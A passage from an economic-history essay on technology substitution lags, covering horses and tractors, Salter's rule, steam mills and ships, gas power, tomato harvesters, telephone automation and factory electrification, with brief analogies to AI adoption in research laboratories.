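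The spread of tractors followed the change in design. Between 1925 and 1930, each additional percentage point of a county's farmland planted in wheat was associated with an extra 0.4 points of growth in tractor ownership, while corn made no difference. From 1930 to 1940, the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up. In Iowa, the share of farms with a tractor rose from 29% to 55% during the decade, despite the Depression.

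The results held up when Gross controlled for farm size, the number of horses, labor costs, mortgage conditions and government relief. The ages of the tractors also support the explanation. In 1940, a farm's newest tractor was much more likely to date from before 1930 in wheat counties, and more likely to date from after 1935 in corn counties. Credit or caution alone would not obviously explain why corn farmers started catching up just as a machine that suited their crop arrived. Credit is also a doubtful explanation because about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930, but only a quarter had a tractor.

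Gross estimates that if tractors had spread through corn country as quickly as through wheat country, about 26% more Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930. This would have saved work equal to roughly 10% of the region's hired farm labor. By 1940, the faster spread would have made little difference. The estimate assumes that corn farms would have responded to a suitable tractor just as wheat farms did, which nobody can check directly.

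### Partial and general substitutes

Engines had been taking work from horses for most of a century before this, yet the number of horses had kept rising. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A railway opened that year, and by 1833 only one coach was left. But trains brought many more people and goods to the stations, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

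The number of horses on American farms also rose during the age of steam, from 10.4 million in 1880 to 19.8 million in 1910, according to the USDA. The increase is weaker evidence that steam raised the demand for horses, because farmers were also cultivating much more land. But steam clearly did not replace horses. A steam tractor could weigh over 30,000 pounds, tended to sink into wet soil and sometimes exploded.

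Railways and steam tractors were *partial substitutes* because they took over only some of the horse's tasks. A partial substitute can even increase demand for the incumbent if it makes the whole activity grow. A *general substitute* can do all of the incumbent's tasks, including any that growth creates, so growth no longer helps the incumbent.

Tractors took over horses' work in stages. The power take-off, a shaft that let the engine drive other equipment directly, made tractors better at pulling harvesting machines. General-purpose designs let them cultivate corn. Rubber tires, introduced in 1932, let them haul loads on roads and between fields, and within six years 95% of new tractors had them. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s.

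In the meantime, many farms used both. Olmstead and Rhode's tables show the change:

| Power on the farm | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals only | 53.0% | 38.8% | 30.5% | 17.4% |
| Animals and tractors | 18.6% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Tractors only | 4.5% | 9.5% | 23.2% | 37.6% |
| Neither | 23.9% | 26.8% | 22.6% | 24.7% |

In 1940, four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules. *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, an essay on the history of farm work, therefore goes too far in arguing that mechanical power made economic sense only if farmers could get rid of their animals entirely. But the essay is right that having to feed the animals anyway reduced the savings. A laboratory has a similar problem if it uses AI for coding but still needs the same researchers to choose and interpret the experiments.

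It is less obvious why a general substitute left horses so little to do. Economists who expect people to keep working alongside very capable AI often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything is relatively less bad at something. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) responds to the objection that horses must have had a comparative advantage too.

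Suppose that a horse can plough two acres a day or haul four tons, while a tractor can plough ten acres or haul 40 tons. In the time it takes to plough an acre, the horse could haul two tons and the tractor four, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs two acres, the tractor has time to haul eight more tons. But if hauling eight tons earns a dollar and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer should still sell the horse. A horse can have a comparative advantage in ploughing and still not earn enough to cover its upkeep.

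One problem with this explanation is that tractors made horses cheaper to feed. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and replacing horses freed that land for other uses. The real price of hay roughly halved between 1910 and 1930. A horse could still plough about as much as before, so the market value of its work must have fallen faster than the price of feed, or some other cost of using it must have become more important.

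Horses probably became uneconomic both because their work lost value and because they became more expensive to keep. Cheap tractor work reduced what a farmer would pay for the same work from a horse, and lower crop prices reduced it further. Horses still needed stables, veterinary care and a great deal of human time. American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal, not counting the time they spent driving them. Tractors had not made that time cheaper, and wages were rising fast. Much of what made horses uneconomic was the cost of the people who had to work with them, so the horse is a poor model of a worker whose only upkeep is food.

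### What counts as the crossover

Manuelli and Seshadri, Olmstead and Rhode, and Gross disagree about what slowed the tractor, but all of their evidence counts against a single national date for the crossover. Many large wheat farms had probably reached crossover for ploughing by the early 1920s. Corn farmers could not replace all their horses before the Farmall, and even the Farmall was too big for small southern farms. International Harvester began selling a smaller, cheaper version in 1934, which made it practical to replace a single horse or mule. In 1940, 45% of farms in the western Corn Belt and northern Plains had a tractor, compared with 4% in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. Many of the southern farms probably reached crossover only when wages rose in the 1940s.

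Farmers took about half a century to switch from horses to tractors if we count from 1902. The lag looks more like 10 to 20 years if we count from when a suitable tractor became cheaper than horses for a given kind of farm. This shorter figure is my rough reading of the evidence, not an estimate from any of the studies. The Depression and wartime limits on tractor production probably lengthened the lag.

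Estimating the crossover date from the machine's price alone can put it much too early, as it would for tractors if we left out wages. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to compare the price of running a model with a researcher's salary and leave out the R&D compute and checking time that each needs. The date could also shift if chips or experienced reviewers became more expensive.

Counting the people still employed can make the crossover look later than it was, just as counting surviving horses did. Hiring is the nearest equivalent in a laboratory to the colt figures, since a company might stop recruiting for a kind of work years before it dismissed anyone already doing it. But hiring also falls when money is short or managers expect too much of the next model, so a drop would need the same caution as the collapse in horse breeding.

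## Installed equipment: why some substitutions took decades and others a few years

Farmers could sensibly keep working the horses they already owned, even years after it stopped making sense to raise new ones. Owning other kinds of equipment delays substitution in the same way, so two users who do identical work can reach crossover years apart because one of them has already paid for the old technology.

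### Salter's rule

The economist Wilfred Salter turned this into a general rule in his 1960 book *Productivity and Technical Change*. He wanted to explain why modern and outdated plants operate side by side in the same industry. His answer, as restated in *The Systemic Downside of Flexible Labour Market Regimes* (Harcourt 2012), is that an old plant can stay open as long as it covers its running costs, but a firm will build a new plant only if it expects the plant to cover its total costs, including a normal profit.

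A new entrant adopts a new method when it costs less in total than the old one, but someone who already owns the old equipment scraps it only when the new method's total cost falls below the old method's running cost.

Suppose the old method costs 100 per unit of output, of which 60 is running costs, such as wages and fuel, and 40 pays for the equipment. The new method costs 90 in total, falling by 5% a year. An entrant would choose the new method today. An owner who has already paid for the old equipment would spend 90 to save 60, so it makes sense to wait about eight years, until the new method costs less than 60.

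If the new method's cost falls at a steady continuous rate g, the wait between the entrant's crossover and the owner's is

wait = ln(old total cost ÷ old running cost) ÷ g

In the example this gives ten years. The eight-year figure is shorter because the new method was already 10% cheaper for entrants when the example began.

| Running costs as a share of the old method's total cost | Wait at g = 5% a year | Wait at g = 100% a year |
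|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 years | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 10 years | 6 months |
| 20% | 32 years | 19 months |

The longest waits matter only if the equipment lasts that long. Once it wears out, its owner has to buy a replacement and faces the same choice as a new entrant.

The rule holds even if owners don't do this calculation. As entrants expand, competition pushes the product's price down towards the new method's total cost. Old plants that cannot cover their running costs at that price lose money and eventually close.

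An owner may replace old equipment sooner if it can be sold, since keeping it means giving up the sale price, or if its running cost rises. In the example, a wage increase that raised the old equipment's running cost from 60 to 75 would cut the owner's wait from eight years to three and a half.

### Water and steam in American mills

The best evidence on owners of old equipment and new entrants comes from flour and lumber mills in the nineteenth-century United States. Steam engines and water wheels both turned a shaft, so a mill owner could change the source of power and keep most of the machinery, suppliers and customers. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the old equipment.

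Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Gaining Steam*, digitized the surviving census records of individual mills from 1850 to 1880 and matched mills from one census to the next. Their main sample covers 689 counties or groups of counties. These shares come from their counts:

| Year | Steam's share of all mills | Steam's share of mill revenue | Share of new mills that used steam |
|---|---|---|---|
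| 1860 | 25% | 42% | 29% |
| 1870 | 32% | 53% | 33% |
| 1880 | 45% | 58% | 47% |

A "new" mill here is one that had opened since the previous census. At the pace of 1860 to 1880, steam would have needed about a century to go from 10% to 90% of mills. In slides for an earlier version of the study, *Technological Stickiness* (2024), Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues similarly report that steam took 100 years to reach its peak.

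Mills that already had water power rarely switched to steam. In 1880, 47% of new mills used steam, but only about 12% of the surviving mills that had used water in 1870 had switched. Of all steam mills in 1880, 84% were new and 5% were converted water mills.

A water mill's owner had usually paid for a dam, a millpond and the right to use the stream. These could cost more than the wheel, and nobody could move them. Hornbeck and colleagues fitted a model of millers' decisions to the census data and estimated that switching to steam cost an owner about two months' revenue more than if the old investment had been fully recoverable. They attribute 93% of this extra cost to the sunk investment and very little to retrofitting or unfamiliarity. That percentage depends partly on their assumption that water equipment had no resale value, which they did not estimate.

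Mill fires provide some less formal evidence. The Luckenbach brothers of Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, had found their creek inadequate as their business grew, but installed steam engines only in 1877, after a fire had destroyed their mill. A distillery and mill in Mifflin, also in Pennsylvania, burned down in 1857, and its owners appear to have changed to steam when they rebuilt. With no working mill left to protect, these owners had the same choice as a newcomer, and they could have rebuilt with water if they had simply preferred it.

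But the original owners can't be the reason the delay lasted decades, since only about a fifth of mills survived from one census to the next, and just 2% of those operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. The more important question is why so many new mills were still built to run on water.

Steam had higher fixed costs than water because even a small steam mill needed a full-time engineer and fireman and burned much the same amount of fuel throughout the day. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that the fixed cost of operating with steam was almost three times that of water, while each additional unit of output cost 9% less to produce. Only a large mill could spread the fixed cost over a lot of flour. Steam was also more expensive to install at first, at about $1,030 in 1850 dollars compared with about $430 for water in a typical county, though its price fell to about $220 during the transition.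 Many small millers therefore started with water. By the time some of them had grown enough to want steam, they already had a dam. Hornbeck and colleagues call this *recurring lock-in*.

The model estimates how long existing investment in water power delayed the switch to steam. If water mills could have switched without losing that investment, steam would have reached 30% of mills in 1854. If they could not have switched at all, it would have taken until 1877. Actual adoption ran roughly halfway between the two.

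A simpler calculation suggests that lock-in had a smaller direct effect. If surviving water mills had used steam in 1880 at the same rate as new mills, steam's share would have been 51% instead of 45%. This probably understates the effect, since surviving mills tended to be larger and had more to gain from steam, and it leaves out how some mills' switching affected the rest. Still, more than half of the new mills in 1880 chose water even though they had no old equipment to protect. Steam grew slowly in large part because small mills reached crossover late.

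The figures for entrants may also be somewhat too high, because the census does not show whether a new business built its mill or bought one. Oliver & Bacon, for example, bought the Canal Mill in Erie, Pennsylvania, in 1865 and immediately converted it to steam. If an old mill changed its name when it was sold, it could appear in the matched records as a new steam mill.

Location, as well as size, affected how quickly mills switched to steam. Water power was expensive in flat or dry places because millers needed larger dams to get the same power. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that a county with one standard deviation less water power than average reached the average county's eventual steam share 38 years sooner. Such a county had more reason to use steam from the beginning, and fewer of its millers had invested in dams.

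It is therefore hard to date steam's crossover. Charles Gwinn built a steam flour mill in Baltimore in 1813 but soon gave up on steam, which cost too much in a city with good water power. *Gaining Steam*, the NBER's short summary of the research, dates the improved engines that made steam a viable alternative to around 1850, while the model in that research starts the transition in 1830. If we used any of these as the single crossover date, we would count many small mills as slow adopters when steam was still more expensive for them.

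Hornbeck and colleagues also tested whether sunk costs always slow a new technology down. They simulated two technologies with the same switching costs, each of which would eventually win half of the market. The one with high fixed costs and cheap production took 16 years to get close to half. The one with low fixed costs got there in its first year, because small new firms could start with it and so never got stuck with the alternative. They mention large language models as a technology that small firms can use without a large upfront investment, although an AI laboratory may have sunk costs of its own.

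### Sailing ships and steamships

When steam overtook sail depended mainly on the length of the voyage. Steamships had to buy coal and store it in space that could have held paying cargo, and longer voyages needed more of it. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* explains that better boilers and pistons got more power from the same coal, so steam could compete over longer and longer distances.

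In the early 1870s, moving a ton of cargo one mile by steamship cost an estimated 11% more on a 5,000-mile voyage, and 14% more on a 10,000-mile voyage, than on a 1,000-mile voyage. Kaukiainen (2004) reports these estimates in *Coal and Canvas*. They come from the economic historian C. Knick Harley, whose work since 1971 is the standard account of the shift from sail to steam.

These differences are small, so a modest improvement in engines could make steamships cheaper than sailing ships over a much larger part of the ocean. Suppose sailing ships cost the same per ton-mile at every distance, and 5% more than steamships on the shortest of these routes. Steamships would be cheaper at 1,000 miles and more expensive at 5,000. If their costs then fell by 6%, they would be cheaper at 5,000 miles too, and a fall of 8% would make them cheaper at 10,000.

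Steamships grew from about a tenth of British merchant tonnage in 1860 to about nine-tenths in 1910, a takeover time of around 50 years. In 1865, the longest route on which steam could compete was the Mediterranean fruit trade, at roughly 3,000 miles. Kaukiainen estimates that steam took about a quarter of a century to become competitive for bulk cargo over long distances.

Sailing ships were also improving, so steam had to catch up with sail while sail's own costs were falling. *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) lists better rigging and faster clipper ships among the reasons that sail remained common on very long routes and in low-value bulk trades such as grain and guano.

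Galofré-Vilà and colleagues examined some 58,000 non-stop voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915 and found that steam shortened them by 61 to 70%. A faster ship can make more voyages a year, which spreads the cost of the ship and its crew over more cargo. Those costs made up about half of a steamship's total, so without its extra speed, carrying the same cargo would have cost more than twice as much. But the advantage seems to have varied a lot by place. An earlier study by Pascali found that steam cut the travel times of ships along the Canadian coast by only 36%. By the same arithmetic, losing that advantage would have raised costs by less than a third.

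The date of the takeover also depends on whether we measure cargo carried or tonnage, because steamships were faster. If a ton of steamship carried about three times as much cargo in a year as a ton of sailing ship, steam carried half of the cargo when it had only a quarter of the tonnage. The British fleet reached that point in the early 1870s, about ten years before steam made up half of its tonnage. The true gap was probably smaller, because time in port reduced the advantage of speed.

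When steamships took over a short route, the owner of a sailing ship could move it to a longer one, an option the owner of a dam did not have. Kaukiainen describes steam gradually forcing sailing vessels into more peripheral trades. This kept existing ships at work, but the displaced ships added to competition on routes that steamships had not yet reached, which could reduce sailing ships' earnings there.

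Steamships even created work for sailing ships at first. They needed coal at stations around the world, and sailing ships could deliver it more cheaply over long distances. *The Collier Problem* cites an estimate that the shipping company P&O needed 170 sailing ships to supply 50 steamships with coal. Like the railways that created more work for horses, early steamships were partial substitutes that depended on the technology they competed with.

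Switching to steam also required deeper harbors, so shipowners who correctly judged that a steamship was worth buying could still have to wait for a port to dredge. Barcelona's harbor was too shallow for large steamships and kept filling with sediment. Officials approved a modernization plan in 1860, but political instability delayed it until after the revolution of 1868. Between 1870 and 1875, the port removed nearly two million cubic meters of sediment.

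Historians disagree about when steam's advantage began and how much it explains. Graham (1956) dated "the ascendancy of the sailing ship" to 1850–85, when steam was already taking over the shorter routes. Historians also disagree about freight rates, which should have fallen once steam became cheaper. Douglass North concluded that better organization mattered more than new machines, because American rates fell before metal steamships arrived. *Ocean Freight Rates and Productivity, 1740–1913* (Harley, 1988) showed that cotton dominated North's figures, and that cotton had become cheaper to ship because merchants packed it more tightly. British rates fell only modestly before 1850, then quickly as metal steamships spread. Between 1870 and 1913, ocean freight rates fell by about half. Harley's explanation fits the timing better. It also fits Salter's rule, since falling freight rates left owners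 of old sailing ships with less and less to cover their running costs.

### Coal and gas power stations

When American power companies began to burn less coal and more gas after 2008, many did not have to build new plants. Developers had built many gas plants around 2000, and most were running well below capacity because gas was expensive. Then new drilling methods made shale gas cheap to extract. The benchmark American gas price fell from an average of about $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to under $3 in 2012.

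A company with both kinds of plant has already paid for both, so each day it only has to compare their running costs, which are mostly fuel. The owner's extra wait in Salter's rule disappears because neither choice requires new equipment.

In 2008, coal generated about 48% of American electricity and gas about 21%. In April 2012, when gas briefly cost around $2 per million BTU, each generated about a third. Gas became somewhat more expensive in 2013, and coal regained part of its share because companies could switch back as easily as they had switched away.

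But although the response to the price was fast, the takeover was fairly slow. For the whole of 2012, gas had about 45% of the combined output of coal and gas, up from 31% in 2008. Along a logistic curve, that pace implies a takeover time of about 29 years, slightly longer than the median in Fisher and Pry's list. Gas passed half of the combined output in 2016 and had reached a little under three-quarters by 2023. Idle gas plants allowed a quick start, but further substitution required building new gas plants and closing coal plants. New pollution rules and the growth of wind and solar power also affected coal's decline.

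The crossover date is uncertain here too, because as the gas price fell, gas became cheaper than coal for some plants well before others. Coal cost much less for plants near a mine than for those at the end of a long railway line. Modern gas plants also need about a third less heat than coal plants to generate the same electricity, so gas can be the cheaper option even when it costs more per unit of heat.

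### The tomato harvester

Tomato growers in California switched to machines much faster. Tomato-harvesting machines had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled each harvest worker's output, but few growers used them at first. Most relied on *braceros*, Mexican laborers who came to the United States on temporary contracts under agreements between the two governments. At its height, the bracero program supplied almost half a million farm workers a year.

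In March 1962, the Kennedy administration raised the wage that farmers had to pay braceros. The Johnson administration ended the bracero program on December 31, 1964. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) found in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* that growers in California began adopting the tomato harvester in large numbers immediately afterwards. Machines picked about 4% of the state's processing tomatoes in 1964 and about 95% in 1968, according to commonly quoted figures. These figures imply a takeover time of around three years.

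Growers had to buy the machines, but they had almost nothing to scrap. Braceros typically came for six weeks to six months, so nearly all of the cost of picking by hand was a running cost. In Salter's terms, the owner's crossover came at almost the same time as the entrant's.

Ohio's tomato growers, who did not depend on braceros, made no such sudden change. This counts against the idea that the machine had simply become good enough in 1965, although a harvester that suited Californian fields may have suited Ohio's less well. Clemens and colleagues also point to voting records in Congress, which show that support for the program fell only among representatives of states that did not rely on it. This makes it less likely that the harvester caused the end of the program because farmers who no longer needed braceros stopped lobbying for them.

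The government had expected wages to rise once the braceros left. Clemens and colleagues calculate that wages in a typical state with many braceros would have risen by about 12% if farmers had kept the same methods and equipment. But they found no sign that wages there rose relative to other states.

They explain this with a model in which hand picking and machine picking are both profitable at the same wage. When workers leave, more growers use machines, and the demand for workers falls along with the supply. On this account, the harvester had reached crossover for some growers before 1965 and was close to it for many others. It is hard to be more precise. The machine's price hadn't suddenly dropped and the recorded wage hadn't suddenly risen, so a forecaster could not have learned from either that most growers were about to switch.

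Losing the braceros led to mechanization in only some crops. Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops had no comparable machine to buy. Clemens and colleagues followed nine of the main bracero crops. Production of tomatoes and cotton, which growers could harvest by machine, dipped only slightly and soon recovered. Five of the six crops without advanced machinery had large and lasting declines. Removing the incumbent speeds up a substitution if the new technology is at or near crossover, but otherwise people may just produce less.

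### Comparing the four cases

| Substitution | Takeover time | What users had to build or buy | What they had to abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water to steam, American mills | About 100 years at the pace of 1860–1880 | Engines and boilers, with staff to run them | Dams, millponds and water rights, with little resale value |
| Sail to steam, British fleet | About 50 years | Steamships, coaling stations and deeper harbors | Little at first, because sailing ships could move to longer routes |
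| Coal to gas, American power stations | About 29 years at the pace of 2008–2012 | Nothing at first, then new gas plants | Nothing at first, then coal plants |
| Hand picking to machines, Californian tomatoes | About 3 years | Harvesters | Almost no equipment |

The order fits Salter's rule, but four cases cannot show that equipment caused the differences. The pressure to switch also built at very different speeds. The price of gas fell by roughly 70% in four years and the bracero program ended on a single day, while steam engines became cheaper over several decades. If the price of installing steam had fallen as fast as the price of gas, millers would surely have abandoned their dams much sooner.

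Comparisons within a single case are more reliable because the people involved faced similar prices. New mills in 1880 were about four times as likely to use steam as surviving water mills, and Hornbeck and colleagues found large differences even within the same county. This is good evidence that old equipment held its owners back, but weaker evidence about the total delay, because a technology can also spread slowly when people with no old equipment have good reasons to choose the older technology.

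## Reorganising the work around the new technology

A miller who switched from water to steam could keep most of the mill's machinery. Many new technologies are harder to swap in. A business that has arranged its equipment, prices and jobs around the old technology may have to change most of them before the new one is useful.

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, is a good example of this kind of delay because its slowness is hard to blame on ignorance, lack of capital or difficult suppliers. It studied automatic switching for years before using it, could easily raise money and made its own equipment. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented automatic switching in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and closed its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles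 to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives, old newspapers and census records to investigate why this took almost 90 years.

### What operators did

In a large city, an "A" operator saw a light on the switchboard when a caller was waiting. She asked whom the caller wanted and usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. Some calls also needed a "tandem" operator to link the two exchanges. At busy times, an A operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a B operator 800 to 1,000.

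The A operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the ticket that the company used for billing. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls and helped people who had a bad number or a faulty line. In the early decades, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), operators also took messages, made wake-up calls, gave out sports scores and sent for the doctor or the police. Each had 50 to 100 assigned customers and got to know them by name.

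Feigenbaum and Gross attribute AT&T's slowness to automate more to the links between call switching and the rest of the business than to the fact that a machine could do only one part of this job. They doubt the second explanation because AT&T gave the leftover tasks to other workers when it did automate.

### What AT&T had to redesign

Telephone numbers are a good example. In a city with several exchanges, callers asked for the name of an exchange followed by four digits, but a dial could send only digits. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that people could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been possible without this small invention.

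They trace changes in many other parts of the business:

| Part of the business | With operators | With dial service |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones and directories | Telephones without dials | A new telephone and directory for every subscriber |
| Customers | Told the operator whom they wanted | Had to learn to dial, from advertisements, film previews and demonstrations |
| Monitoring and help | The operator who took the call | New arrangements for monitoring, information and emergencies |
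| Exchanges | Switchboards | Automatic equipment, new wiring and sometimes a new building |
| Calls to exchanges that had not converted | One operator spoke to another | Semi-mechanical switchboards to connect the two systems |
| Costs and prices | Mostly wages, which rose with use | More fixed costs, with regulators deciding on any change in price |

Some customers disliked having to dial. According to Price, Bell's managers had long seen this as a reason to keep operators, because an "automatic" system gave the customer more to do.

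Converting an exchange took years of planning and installation. The local company had to prepare the building, hand out telephones, train subscribers and find temporary operators for jobs that were about to disappear. Then, usually at midnight on a Saturday, technicians took a few minutes to cut the wires to the old switchboard and connect the new equipment.

Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates of these conversions and compared cities before and after. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by 0.44 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%, although Feigenbaum and Gross describe the drop as nearly 50%. The numbers of clerks, mechanics, managers and electrical engineers rose by roughly 7 to 14%, while the number of electricians fell by about 10%. Automation clearly changed jobs beyond the switchboard, but the same changes would have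 appeared if reorganizing had been easy and AT&T had been waiting only for better machines.

### Why automating one task may not pay

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how links between tasks can hold up automation. A firm carries out several activities, each of which combines a task of its own with one task that all the activities share. At AT&T, the shared task was call switching, and one of the activities might be billing. The running cost of each activity is

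cost = 1 − (α ÷ 2) × (number of its two tasks that machines do) − β (if people do both tasks, or machines do both)

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of having the two tasks work in the same way. Suppose that α is 0.20 and β is 0.15:

| What the firm automates | Running cost of each activity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 |
| Only the shared task | 0.90 |
| Everything | 0.65 |

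Automating only the shared task raises costs, even if the machine is free. This happens whenever β is more than half of α. Automating everything would cut running costs by almost a quarter, but a firm with ten activities would have to pay for eleven conversions instead of one. If the conversions are too expensive, the firm will keep the old system until the machines improve enough, then change everything together.

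Feigenbaum and Gross did not estimate α or β for AT&T, so the model shows how interdependence could have caused a delay but not how much of the 90 years it explains. The company also ran manual and dial exchanges side by side for almost 60 years, so the two systems could evidently work together across the network, even if a single exchange had to change all at once.

The model also makes it harder to say when crossover came. If a firm is waiting because the redesign would cost more than it saves, crossover has not happened yet. Once the redesign becomes worthwhile, the years spent planning and installing it are part of the adoption lag.

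### Large cities and small towns

In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic equipment offered neither real savings nor better service. The company tested the equipment almost continuously from 1907. By 1917, the machines could match operators on speed and errors, and AT&T began recommending them to its regional companies, but only for large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators.

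Large cities automated first because manual switching became more complicated as the network grew. Q subscribers form Q(Q − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, so 100 subscribers form 4,950 pairs and 45,000 form more than a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service is proportional to the number of pairs. A city with ten times as many subscribers would then save about 100 times as much by automating.

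That assumption probably exaggerates the difference, because people don't call everyone they could. Census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross reproduce imply about 2,100 calls per telephone in 1902 and 1,700 in 1937. Telephone companies also needed fewer employees per million calls in 1917 than in 1902, before AT&T had automated anything. Calls in big cities took more work because they often passed through two or three operators, but the cost of a call cannot have risen nearly as fast as the number of pairs.

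City size still predicts the order of conversion very well. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had dial service in at least some areas, as did 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Across the Bell System, the share of telephones with dial service rose from 32% in 1930 to 60% in 1940. At that pace, the takeover time would be about 38 years, although the Depression slowed conversions for part of the decade. More than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, many of them served by small exchanges that had little to gain from converting. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it finally converted.

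But the first automatic exchange had opened in a small town, La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. The early adopters were independent companies that competed with Bell, mostly in small towns and the countryside. Price argues that this was because automatic equipment became more expensive per customer as a network grew, which seems to contradict Feigenbaum and Gross. Both could be right if manual and automatic service both became more expensive with size, since the incentive to automate depends on the difference between the two costs. Small towns also had another reason to automate, because it was hard to provide an operator all night for a handful of calls. Large cities needed machines that could work with the exchanges still using operators, and these took longer to develop.

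Price also disagrees with Feigenbaum and Gross about wages. Price thinks rising wages during and after the First World War were probably the main reason Bell changed its mind. AT&T also mentioned wages and a shortage of suitable operators in its own records. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs did not convert any sooner. This is decent evidence that local labor shortages don't explain why some cities converted first, but a nationwide rise in wages could still have persuaded AT&T to begin.

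AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have made it less interested in cutting costs. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation encouraged it to buy equipment, because regulators set prices to allow a return on its capital. Automation was also slow under other systems. Britain, where the post office ran the telephones, opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia opened its first in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1991. American regulation is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause, but these comparisons are weaker evidence about monopoly, since neither country had much competition. In the United States, the companies that had to compete for customers automated first.

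### From one shaft to many motors

Factories faced a similar problem when they began to use electricity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how power reached the machines before then. A steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal *line shaft*, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to each machine. The shafts and belts kept turning all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows beside the shaft, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

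In 1885, Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable electric motors of more than one horsepower. Many of the first factories to use motors put them where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor had not changed.

In the 1890s, some factories began to use *group drive*, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. This let them turn off one department while another kept working, and gave them more freedom in designing buildings. In 1897, for example, the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six wings, which would have been hard to reach with a single system of shafts.

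*Unit drive* went further and gave every machine its own motor. Manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the others. With no belts overhead, they could install cranes and better lighting.

Most of the benefit came from this new layout. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total. By contrast, a 1901 summary of manufacturers' experience reported that output rose by 20 to 30% or more in many cases with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports probably overstate the typical gain, because they came from firms that had chosen to install electric drive and were describing it to fellow enthusiasts. Even so, a manufacturer who compared only power costs would have missed most of the benefit of switching.

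The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call these two kinds of change *point solutions* and *system solutions*. A point solution replaces one part and leaves the rest alone, as the motor at Taftville did. Hybrid corn was close to this, because farmers could plant it without changing much else. A system solution redesigns the work to take advantage of the new technology, as unit drive did.

A laboratory can start using AI coding tools without changing the rest of its work, because the tools use the same files, programs and written instructions as human engineers. Larger gains may require the laboratory to change other steps, such as how people check the extra code. But unlike an electric motor in a factory, an AI system can do some of that redesign itself, for example by rewriting the laboratory's testing software.

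### When the productivity gains arrived

Devine's figures show electricity spreading through American factories well before productivity took off:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

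Between 1909 and 1929, electricity spread at a pace that implies a takeover time of about 37 years. Output per hour rose by 12% in the first decade and 72% in the second. Nobody collected complete figures on how factories distributed their power, but Devine concludes from engineering debates, textbooks and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War.

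The economist Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. He argued that a technology like electricity delivers its full benefits only after other inventions and new ways of organizing work have developed around it. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital. A cause that affected nearly all of manufacturing, as electricity did, fits this broad speedup better than a series of separate inventions does.

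But war and then new laws had also ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright think higher wages and electrification reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much effect either would have had alone.

International evidence only partly supports their account. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) compares the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany. Labor productivity growth accelerated in every country but Germany, and earliest in the United States, where electricity spread fastest. German productivity grew quickly between the wars, but no faster than in earlier good periods. The disruption of the First World War might explain this exception, and four countries are too few for a strong test.

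Ristuccia and Solomou also separated the long-run trend from booms and recessions, and dated most of the American acceleration to 1906–24. By that dating, productivity began to improve while motors still supplied less than a quarter of factory power, and long before unit drive was common. Either electricity began to raise productivity sooner than David's account suggests, or something else caused the early part of the acceleration.

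### Was it organization, or cost and quality?

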